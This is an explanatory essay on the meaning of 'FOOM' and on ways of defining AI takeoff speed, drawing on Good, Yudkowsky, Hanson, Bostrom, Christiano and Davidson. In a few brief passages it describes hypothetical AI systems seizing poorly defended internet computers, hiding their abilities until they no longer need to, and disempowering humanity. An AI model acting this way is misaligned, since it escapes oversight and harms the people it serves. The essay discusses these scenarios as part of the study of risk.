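# What "FOOM" means as a description of AI takeoff speed, and why a fast takeoff is hard to judge from inside it

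## Background: self-improving AI, takeoff and the word "FOOM"

FOOM is the informal name for an AI system's very fast, self-driven rise from modest capability to far beyond human capability. The idea is that an AI system good enough at AI research could improve itself, which would make it better at improving itself further, and it might surpass its makers before they had time to react. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the typical scenario, in which a small team builds a system that goes from "unimpressive" to superintelligent within a very short time.

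People argue about takeoff speed mostly because it determines how many chances there are to correct a mistake. If the climb from human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI takes decades, researchers can study each generation of systems and fix what goes wrong, and governments can legislate at close to their usual pace. If it takes a weekend, the system's original flaws will still be there when nobody can overrule it any longer. Speed also affects who ends up with power, because in a fast takeoff a project that is a few weeks ahead could gain a lead that no rival can close.

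### Good's argument

The idea is about fifty years older than the word. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once people had a good enough machine they could put it to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. The version that everyone cites came six years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it is short enough to set out in full:

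1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was obedient enough to explain how people could control it. People who quote the line tend to leave out this condition.

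The step from 3 to 4 may not hold, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. People, for example, are far better designers than chimpanzees but have not yet redesigned the human brain. The usual reply is that software is much easier to inspect and edit than a brain. This is plausible, but it adds a premise to the argument.

The four steps of the argument also don't specify how long a round of design takes, or how much better each new machine is than the last. If every generation needed twenty years of factory building, all the premises could hold and people would have ample time to watch. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the machines would improve forever without passing a fixed limit, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 2. The premises therefore don't establish an "explosion", and most of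 the later dispute is about how quickly the gains would come and how large they would be, which Good left out.

### Recursive self-improvement

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord restates Good's idea as a loop. One AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on, with each better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, a term Ord credits to a 2001 work by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement. The loop can run without causing an explosion if each round brings only a small improvement.

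In practice, the loop might start when a company asks an AI model that can program to find a cheaper way to train the next model. The model codes a change to the training procedure, runs one small experiment with the change and one without it, and keeps the change if it improves the score. After hundreds of such experiments, the company trains a new model with all the changes that helped and gives it the same task. The new model writes code with fewer bugs and wastes fewer experiments on bad ideas, so the next round goes faster or gets further.

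No program in this story edits itself while it runs, although in 2008 people more often imagined a machine rewriting its own source code. The difference matters less than one might expect. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that an AI able to write a better AI can do so whether or not the new code counts as part of itself.

Uses of "recursive self-improvement" differ widely in how much of the work people still do. Ord applies the term to everything from cases where humans do almost all of the work to cases where AI does most of it. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*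 (2026), found the same range of usage among the leading companies. In it, the computer scientist John Thickstun of Cornell University observes that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Recursive self-improvement therefore began some time ago by Ord's definition but has not begun by Anthropic's. Anyone who reads that it is "near" or "already here" needs to know which definition the speaker is using.

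In the same report, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, explains that the human share matters so much because AI works far faster than people do, so the loop speeds up as people leave it. If a person must approve every experiment, the process can go no faster than that person reads.

### Where the word came from

"Foom" entered the discussion through a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a sudden local jump a serious possibility; Hanson, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recalls, expected something gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On 19 November Hanson published a summary of his opponent's position under the title "AI Go Foom". The word stands only in the title, without any explanation. In the comments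 Yudkowsky used it in capitals, for a curve of self-improvement that shoots upward instead of staying flat. The posts later became a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, whose foreword glosses "foom" as generally intelligent AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly. (The book dates Hanson's post to 10 November. That must be a misprint, because the post quotes a passage from 18 November.)

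Hanson's title is the earliest use of "FOOM" that one commenter could find, under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anti foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing*. But Hanson was summing up someone else's view and evidently expected his readers to know the word, so it may well be older.

FOOM imitates a sound. *LessWrong jargon*, a glossary from the web forum where much of this discussion has taken place, defines it as "Onomatopoetic vernacular for an intelligence explosion." The capitals have led some readers to take it for an acronym. In July 2011 a reader asked on the discussion page of LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* what the letters stood for, and an editor answered that it was not an acronym. Another reader, commenting on *Hard Takeoff*, had found the definition "the sound of a muffled explosion" and objected that an intelligence explosion would presumably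 not be muffled. A reader of the newsletter Uncharted Territories knew that it was a word like "zoom" but still kept reading it as an acronym. Any phrase that spells FOOM out letter by letter is therefore a later invention. Made-up histories of the word also circulate. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum corrected one produced by OpenAI's GPT-4, which involved a book published years after the word was in use.

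### Takeoff and timelines

The more sober term is *takeoff*, the period between a lower and a higher threshold of AI capability. People often set the lower threshold at "human-level" AI. LessWrong's entry on takeoff defines the higher one as AI that is superintelligent and capable enough to control the fate of civilization. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI gets from the lower threshold to the higher one.

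By the same entry, a soft takeoff lasts years or decades, perhaps because the AI has to wait for feedback from the physical world in real time. A hard takeoff, also called "an AI going FOOM", lasts minutes, days or months. The boundary is loose (a rise over eighteen months could count as either), and people would experience a takeoff of minutes very differently from one of months. One commenter under *Hard Takeoff* instead took the phrase to mean "foom without warning", which depends on what people see coming and could apply to a short rise or a long one.

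A *timeline* is the date at which someone expects a milestone. People often confuse it with takeoff speed, because "slow" can describe both a distant date and a gradual rise. Hanson and Yudkowsky kept the two fairly distinct in their 2008 debate. Near the start, Hanson listed what they seemed to agree on, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, even though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. They disagreed about what would happen once it arrived. Suppose a reader in 2008 expected human-level AI in 2090 and also believed the story that Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky, in which a single computer goes "in a few days" from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. That reader had a timeline of eighty-two years and a takeoff of less than a week. Someone could just as coherently expect human-level AI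 next year, followed by thirty years of steady improvement.

Neither belief supports the other very much. If a model passes some test years ahead of forecasts, that suggests AI will reach human level sooner, but it doesn't show how long takeoff will last after that.

### Linear, exponential and faster

Arguments about takeoff use the distinction between linear, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky illustrates the first two with a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so total receipts grow linearly. An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds earns interest on a larger base each year, which produces exponential growth with a constant doubling time. If the interest rate also rises as the investor gets richer, growth is faster than exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

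The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and all reach 2 after four years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| 7.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | no finite value |

The linear quantity gains a quarter of its starting value every year, and the exponential one doubles every four years. In the last column, the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so any number of doublings fits within eight years. Mathematicians call this growth hyperbolic. Its formula reaches infinity at a finite date, though a real process would run into some limit first. Some other kinds of growth also outpace every exponential but never reach infinity. In year 2, the hyperbolic quantity is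 still the smallest of the three.

Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast". In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that pays 1% a year. Its balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. An economy growing at 3% doubles in about 23 years. Computing capacity doubled every eighteen months, or about 33 times in fifty years, and so grew by a factor of roughly ten billion.

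Felten doubted that much in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human population had done so over the long run, its growth rate rising from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. If that is right, a process can grow faster than exponentially and still show no noticeable change to the people alive during most of it. A FOOM would also not require faster-than-exponential growth (the last column of the table), since a quantity that doubles every day grows by a factor of about a thousand in ten days. Yudkowsky expected the curve to steepen once improving computers did the research on computers, but he said explicitly that he was not claiming it would go to infinity.

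These questions have become practical in late 2026 because AI does a growing share of AI research at the leading companies. In September Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. "Leads" here means that, under human supervision, Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt. ABC News also reported OpenAI's announcement of an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is harder to establish how much faster this makes the work as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside evaluator's attempt to do so.

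## The separate claims packed into "FOOM"

Yudkowsky explained what he meant by FOOM on 1 December 2008, in a post that is now a chapter of the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He expected "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "FOOM" meant "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop. That technology would probably include molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule.

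In this passage "FOOM" means the height the system reaches, and a separate word covers the speed of the rise. Yudkowsky had used FOOM for the upward curve itself the month before, in his comment under Hanson's post. A reader on LessWrong later objected that a word for a process shouldn't name the level at which the process ends, since a civilization could reach the same level slowly. Molecular nanotechnology might be a homework exercise in the twenty-ninth century without anything having gone foom. The objection is fair, though many ordinary words are used both ways ("flood" can mean the rising of a river or the water left in the street afterwards).

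The gloss also uses two standards of comparison. "Anything else around" compares the system with its surroundings, while the decades of technology compare it with what people could do by themselves. The two standards agree as long as one system improves and the rest of the world stays the same. If many systems improve together, each might do decades of human work in a week without being much smarter than anything else around. Whether a machine has "foomed" in Yudkowsky's sense therefore depends partly on how capable the other systems around it are.

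### Five claims

The full story combines at least five claims:

1. *Speed.* The rise takes little time.
2. *Shape.* The rise is abrupt, with a sharp break from the earlier trend.
3. *Locality.* The rise happens in one system or project, and not across the whole economy.
4. *Mechanism.* The AI's own work on improving AI drives the rise.
5. *Height.* The system ends up far above everything else.

People most often confuse the speed of growth with its shape. A quantity that has doubled every three days since measurements began grows very fast, but its growth rate has never changed. An economy that stagnates for a thousand years and then starts to grow by 1% a year shows a clear break, but its growth is still slow. Yudkowsky's model for an abrupt break was a nuclear pile, where a tiny change can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. It dies out if each neutron leads on average to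 0.9994 further neutrons, and grows if the figure is 1.0006. He thought an AI's ability to improve itself might cross a similar threshold. Astral Codex Ten reports his later qualification that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time.

Yudkowsky was less committed to a particular speed than his phrase "weeks or hours" suggests. Ten days after using it, he wrote that his argument would still hold if a FOOM took two years. He calculated that a 2 GHz processor can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. On that scale the range from a week to a century is narrow, and he saw no reason to expect an AI's development to fall inside it.

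The mechanism, self-improvement, is also separable from the speed. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to the field, treats FOOM as more or less a synonym of "hard takeoff" and points out that a hard takeoff does not require self-improvement. Yudkowsky gave an example in *Hard Takeoff*, where he imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, until it takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. The extra hardware alone makes it more capable, and may also push its self-improvement past the threshold. AISafety.info adds that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement by human researchers may produce large enough leaps before self-improvement gets going. Paul Christiano, by contrast, considers an intelligence explosion very likely but expects a slow takeoff.

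Yudkowsky did not always treat locality as part of the meaning of "FOOM". In December 2008 he described Hanson's picture of the future, with many AIs trading improvements, as a "collective FOOM". His technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identifies the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. *New report*, the announcement of that work, lists among its questions whether to expect a "local" FOOM in one project or a "global" one across the economy.

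Height requires locality, but a local rise doesn't always produce height. If all the leading systems rise equally, none ends up far above the others. A rise inside a single project, however, may only bring a lagging system level with its rivals.

### The dispute over locality

Hanson accepted more of the prediction than his reputation as the skeptic suggests. He wrote that past trends gave some reason to watch for a several-year transition, within the next century, to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster than today. He also thought sudden jumps in growth were more likely than continuous acceleration. He doubted that a single project could make such a jump by itself, and he called this issue of locality "the real sticking point".

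Yudkowsky's case begins with an optimization process, his term for anything that can find the rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Natural selection does this, and so do human engineers. In both cases, what does the searching hardly changes while its products accumulate. Cats did not improve the natural selection that produced them, though a few of its inventions, such as sexual reproduction, did. People produced modern science with much the same brains that the first farmers had.

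An AI could break this pattern. Suppose it stores its memories with an algorithm, and a programmer asks it to write a better one. For the AI, this is a programming problem like any other. But once it installs the solution, the algorithm it found becomes part of the AI, which is then slightly better when it starts on the next problem.

Yudkowsky expressed the change as the replacement of one equation by another:

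y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y)

When y = f(t), output depends only on how much time has passed, but when dy/dt = f(y), the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. If f is a simple multiple, y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, and linear growth turns into exponential growth, as with the reinvested bond interest described earlier. Yudkowsky concluded that a system fed back into itself in this way should either stall or grow explosively. One of his examples of stalling was a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run), which can optimize itself once, run perhaps 50% faster and never improve again. Another was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, which improved some of its own rules for finding rules and then stopped making progress. Progress at a comfortable human pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he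 thought very unlikely.

The algebra is too weak to support this conclusion. One of the examples in Yudkowsky's comments was dy/dt = log y, which, from any starting value above 1, grows forever at only somewhat more than a straight-line pace, neither stalling nor exploding. Yudkowsky didn't think such equations could describe a real self-improving AI, so his argument rests more on evolution. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, even though people can do vastly more with it. He inferred that the search for better brains had not run into diminishing returns by the time it reached human intelligence. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. A commenter under *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom*, a later LessWrong discussion of Hanson's post, identified the key assumption, which is that the difficulty of the next insight must not rise faster than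 the intelligence available to find it.

Explosive feedback need not be local, because an entire economy of AI systems could feed its improvements back into itself. Yudkowsky therefore needed a further argument, that improvements do not transfer easily from one AI to another. If two AIs with different designs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own internal concept, and neither can use the other's. He observed that AI developers in 2008 could obtain databases of examples but could not buy finished "cognitive content" to plug into a new program. It was easier to let each program learn everything afresh. If this remained true, a system that improved itself would keep its gains and any further gains that built on them. He also thought that one large mind would outperform many small ones, because a thousand scientists who together read and discuss all the papers in a field are not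 equivalent to one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly.

Hanson's opening example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his group to build tools that would help it build better tools, which is very close to the loop Yudkowsky feared. The group had years of funding and a better idea of where computing was going than almost anyone else. But it never gained a dominant position, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better tools did not help his engineers produce the next ones much sooner. This answer is reasonable, but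 it leaves open how anyone could recognize a strong enough loop in advance.

The example depends on Hanson's distinction between a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and its content, the many small parts that developers can add or replace one by one. Developers can share content easily if they follow common standards. If AI improves mainly through content, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but one project could hardly get far ahead of the rest. So a local FOOM needs a series of powerful architectural insights that one team finds and the others miss. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. Hanson thought that would be "nowhere near enough", because a project in a basement would need to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude to overtake the world.

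Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed partly about how much the AI would have to improve, and they had no agreed unit for measuring this. Yudkowsky imagined that people would spend some years pushing the AI to a critical point. From there it would need to improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, with more improvement to follow. A factor of a million is six orders of magnitude, so on this estimate Hanson's twenty insights might have been enough.

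They also drew opposite lessons from the rise of humans over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky saw a modest change in brain design that helped in every field at once. Hanson credited culture, which brings little benefit until a species can pass on enough of it. Language and free hands took humans over that threshold, and chimpanzees could neither copy them nor trade with them. He argued that latecomers did better in later transitions. Farming spread about half through the first farmers' expansion and half through neighbors who copied them, and Edinburgh gained from its early start in the Industrial Revolution without conquering the world. On his account, a jump is less local when information spreads more easily.

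Yudkowsky had a fallback argument that does not depend on locality. AIs might keep pace with one another and still leave humanity behind, because nobody can install a software upgrade in a human brain. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily dispossess people without endangering those institutions. Readers who find this unconvincing have reason to fear a rise in capability shared by many AIs as well as a local one.

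In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. They argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience voted for the proposition and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against, and many more were undecided. Hanson technically won, though he remarked that the contrarian usually does.

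Hanson restated his objection in 2014, after reading *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks on average, and that each task draws on many specialized modules. To innovate better than everyone else at everything, a system would need better versions of thousands of modules, far more than one project can invent. Feedback doesn't solve the problem, because better software also helps everyone outside the project write better software. Secrecy would keep rivals from copying the project's improvements, but it would also deprive the project of the income from selling them. Hanson compared people who fear a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging one and waving it about in the town square.

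The 2014 version is the most useful statement of his case, because it turns locality into a question about two growth rates. A project can overtake the world only if it improves faster than the world does. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research is therefore not yet evidence for a local FOOM, because the leading project would also have to get more of the speedup than its competitors. The weak point is the step from "many modules" to "many inventions". If one general learning method can produce all the modules, a better method improves them all at once, much as Yudkowsky thought had happened with the human brain.

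Hanson and Yudkowsky each made a claim that has since held up poorly. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Developers built today's language models in a way fairly close to this, by training one general design on an enormous amount of text. He also said, more accurately, that an AI would have to inherit large chunks of what humanity knows, which the text provides. Yudkowsky's premise was that finished cognitive content isn't shared or sold. But companies routinely download a trained network and adapt it to their own products, and most of the leading systems are variants of a single design, the transformer. Locality remains an open question, though, because the companies with the strongest models usually keep the trained networks to themselves.

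### Later uses

Writers who took up the word have kept different parts of its original meaning. Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, uses it for a rise from the capability of a single human to that of human civilization "in a matter of only days or hours", after which the AI disempowers or destroys humanity. This is a stricter requirement for speed than Yudkowsky's, which allowed two years. Cannell also adds a sixth claim, about what the AI does after the rise. That depends on the AI's goals and the defenses it meets as well as on its abilities.

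Cannell considers such a rise possible but unlikely, partly because of the hardware it would need. An AI that redesigns itself has to train the new version. He estimated that training a human-level system takes between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and that all the world's high-end AI chips together could perform about 10<sup>26</sup> a day. If each further level of capability takes ten times as much computing as the one before, then on the higher estimate an AI in control of every chip would need about ten days for the first step above human level. On the lower estimate it might climb three levels in a week. Cannell wrote when GPT-4 was among the largest models, and he expected better hardware to change the figures. The calculation also leaves out large gains in software efficiency. Yudkowsky's case largely depends on such gains, but Cannell argues separately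 that they are unlikely. Even if Cannell is right, his argument addresses only the claim about speed, because a slower rise could still be local and reach the same level of capability.

Others define the term differently. A commenter under *As a FOOM skeptic, can I ask you to show your reasoning* says a rise is not a FOOM if years pass between improvements "during which time the rest of the world is also improving". This definition again depends on what happens outside the AI. A commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* endorses the idea of a "relatively-slow-foom", which would be a contradiction in terms for Cannell. Some LessWrong readers use the word only for self-improvement, whatever its speed.

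### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases show how much the choice matters. In each, AI eventually becomes able to do decades of human research in a week.

In one hypothetical takeoff, AI systems at fifty firms begin to improve one another's code after years of steady progress. The firms trade every improvement overnight, and within a week all fifty systems have become more capable together.

In one scenario, a firm's AI takes over the firm's research after a decade of small gains. Growth picks up sharply within a month and continues for three years. The firm shares nothing, and no one else's AI comes close to matching its own.

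In one hypothetical case, human researchers at a single firm discover, without any help from AI, a much better way to train a model. They start a training run on Friday evening, and by Monday they have a system far more capable than any other.

In one scenario, a firm builds a self-improving system that doubles in capability every three days from when it is switched on, when it can do almost nothing. Still doubling at that rate, it goes from human level to a thousand times that level in a month. No other system comes close to it.

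| Case | Fast | Abrupt | In one project | Self-driven | Far above everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty firms, one week | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Above people, but not above one another |
| One firm, three years | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One firm, one weekend | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One firm, steady doubling | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Yudkowsky's phrase about being smarter than anything else around is the whole definition of FOOM, all three single-firm cases count, including the one that lasts three years, and the fifty-firm case does not. If FOOM means a quick and sudden transition, as AISafety.info describes it, the fifty-firm case and the weekend case count. If it means self-improvement, every case except the weekend counts. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of what will happen and still disagree about whether to call it FOOM.

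The cases also call for different precautions. With fifty firms, no single owner gains control over the others, but a government has only a week to act. In the three-year case, the government has time to pass laws, though it may be facing a company that grows more powerful every month.

The "No" for the three-year rise is the least certain entry in the table. It follows from the timescale of "weeks or hours", but Yudkowsky was willing to allow two years, and nothing in his argument justifies accepting two years but not three.

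## Ways of defining takeoff speed

Whether three years is too long for a FOOM depends on when takeoff is said to start and end. Writers have chosen very different start and end points, and some don't measure takeoff speed in years at all. Matthew Barnett found that when he asked people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff what they meant, they described something he hadn't expected. His survey, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, collects about a dozen definitions.

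### From human level to superintelligence

The best-known takeoff durations come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measures takeoff from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intelligence of everyone alive. According to Barnett, Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

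The ranges differ in how much time they leave governments and researchers to respond. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. His reasoning, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out, uses a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so when it is higher, the same effort achieves less. Bostrom expected the effort to grow once AI reached human level, at first because people would invest more and later because the AI itself would do the work. He expected recalcitrance to fall or stay level. The guide's author did not think the argument held. A comment under the guide objects that the effort going into individual projects often increases without those projects growing to rival the rest of the world.

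Bostrom's ranges leave gaps (a takeoff of three weeks is neither fast nor moderate), and other writers put the boundaries elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeoff of months as fast and one of years or decades as slow. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast by theirs.

The starting point causes more trouble than the boundaries. Suppose a machine reads a million times faster than a person but reasons slightly worse. Another comment under the guide points out that if its reasoning then improves to match a person's, it will be superintelligent almost immediately. By Bostrom's definition, that takeoff would last almost no time, even if the machine had taken thirty years to reach that point. Tobias Baumann, whose proposal Barnett includes, distrusts thresholds such as "human-level" because AI is likely to overtake people in some fields and not in others.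 He would instead track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity grows.

Bostrom also named a point partway through takeoff, the "crossover", beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Someone who worries mainly about self-improvement might measure takeoff speed from that point. Ordinary companies are far from crossover. In the guide's example, Google makes web search 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast.

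### Counting jobs

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined takeoff using a share of the economy instead of "human level". In his 2023 model, takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and ends when it can do all of them. An AI "can do" a job if it is intelligent enough in principle, so an AI that understands plumbing perfectly can do a plumber's job even if nobody has connected it to a robot body.

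*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an article on Astral Codex Ten, explains how Davidson converted these thresholds into a number of years. He first estimated how much more computing it would take to train the 100% system than the 20% system, after adjusting for improvements in software. The article puts the training of GPT-4 at about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and the median estimate for human-level AI at 10<sup>35</sup>. The 20% system had to fall between the two, and Davidson thought the systems of the time were still well short of it. He estimated the gap between the 20% and 100% systems at one to nine orders of magnitude, most likely about four.

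He then asked how quickly developers would cross the gap. He expected training runs to grow about tenfold a year before takeoff, and at that pace four orders of magnitude would take four years. In his simulations, AI systems do more and more of the research, and the crossing takes about three years. He expected AI to far surpass people within one to twelve months after that.

This definition is easier to use than Bostrom's because economists already have statistics on jobs and wages, but it still depends on someone noticing when AI passes 20%. The article's author said he would worry less about three years if he were sure AI could not already do 20% of jobs.

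### Christiano's output test

In 2018, Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require a definition of human-level AI. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Without this requirement, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles will normally lie inside a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

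World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten. It would have to grow by an average of 19% a year to double in four years, and by 100% to double in one. The test depends only on the order of these doublings and sets no limit on how long anything takes. The faster-than-exponential quantity in the earlier table doubles over its first four years and doesn't double within a single year until year 6, so it counts as a slow takeoff, even though its formula reaches infinity two years later. When each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, the takeoff is slow as long as that fraction is at least a quarter.

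Output might also never double in a year. Barnett calls this "no takeoff" and suggests growth of 30% in one year as a rough dividing line. Superintelligent computers could exist in this scenario, as long as they don't make the economy grow very fast.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because impressive inventions usually have slightly worse predecessors, and a slightly worse version of something very useful is still very useful. He therefore expected AI that can double output in four years to arrive before AI that can double it in one. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

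In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the record of an online discussion, Yudkowsky replied that predecessors exist but need not be useful. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. He argued that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that people have, but far less than 10% of the impact.

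Christiano had already replied to the example of the chimpanzees. He argued that evolution was not selecting them for science or toolmaking, so a small change could bring a huge gain that nobody had been looking for, whereas AI companies do look for usefulness and would find such gains early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump overnight, but few companies would make that mistake. This seems to me the better argument about chimpanzees, though it doesn't answer the example of the nuclear pile, because the physicists in Chicago were trying to build exactly what they built.

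Yudkowsky also doubted that output would show the change. Output depends on what people permit and adopt as well as on what AI can do. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. An AI might also hide its abilities until it no longer needs to. He therefore expected growth to stay near its usual rate until the world ended abruptly. He was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before a "one-year doubling", if an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as one.

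### Smooth and jumpy progress

Barnett prefers to define takeoff by whether it breaks with past trends. He took the idea from Katja Grace, whose wording appears in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. A discontinuity is an advance that raises some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the past rate. If chess programs improve by 50 rating points a year and a new one is 500 points better, the discontinuity is ten years. Barnett calls a takeoff "continuous" if it stays roughly on the earlier trend.

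A continuous takeoff can also be a hard takeoff, as Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out, though the word "continuous" may seem to rule that out. In mathematics, a continuous function never skips a value, however steeply it climbs. Suppose a system's score on some scale rises a thousandfold in eight days. At a constant growth rate, the score rises by about a thousandth of one percent each second, so someone who checked it every second would never see it jump. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with the face of Mount Everest, where each spot is about as high as the spots a millimeter away, but the slope is too steep to ski down safely.

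Steady growth can also have sudden effects. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200 in a later year, society changes completely. Anyone who later found the right scale would see that the growth rate had been the same throughout.

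A claim that progress was smooth must specify a scale and a trend. Barnett notes that technology advanced much faster from 1800 to 1900 than in the century before, and a forecaster who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have missed the Industrial Revolution. But the graph of British GDP that Astral Codex Ten reproduces shows the same revolution as part of one smooth exponential curve.

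### What is wrong with "slow"

The label "slow" has never been a good description of the views it is applied to. Hanson, the original opponent of FOOM, thought that AI could make the economy double within months. Barnett puts "slow" in quotation marks when he classifies Hanson's view, because Hanson's disagreement was about locality (whether a single AI project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world) rather than speed.

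Christiano's slow takeoff can bring superintelligence sooner than a fast one. If progress is gradual, early AI systems speed up research a little and better ones speed it up more, whereas if progress depends on a late breakthrough, AI gives researchers little help until then. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* graphs the two curves separately and adds that the "slow" curve would be higher at every point if the graphs were overlaid. Christiano had similarly written that AI would have "a larger impact on the world, sooner" in a slow takeoff.

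In 2021, Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to arrive later than he did, counting from the present. The effects come early only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and that date depends on one's beliefs about how intelligence scales. On the graph he considered correct, the slow curve starts to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, and reaches the top later.

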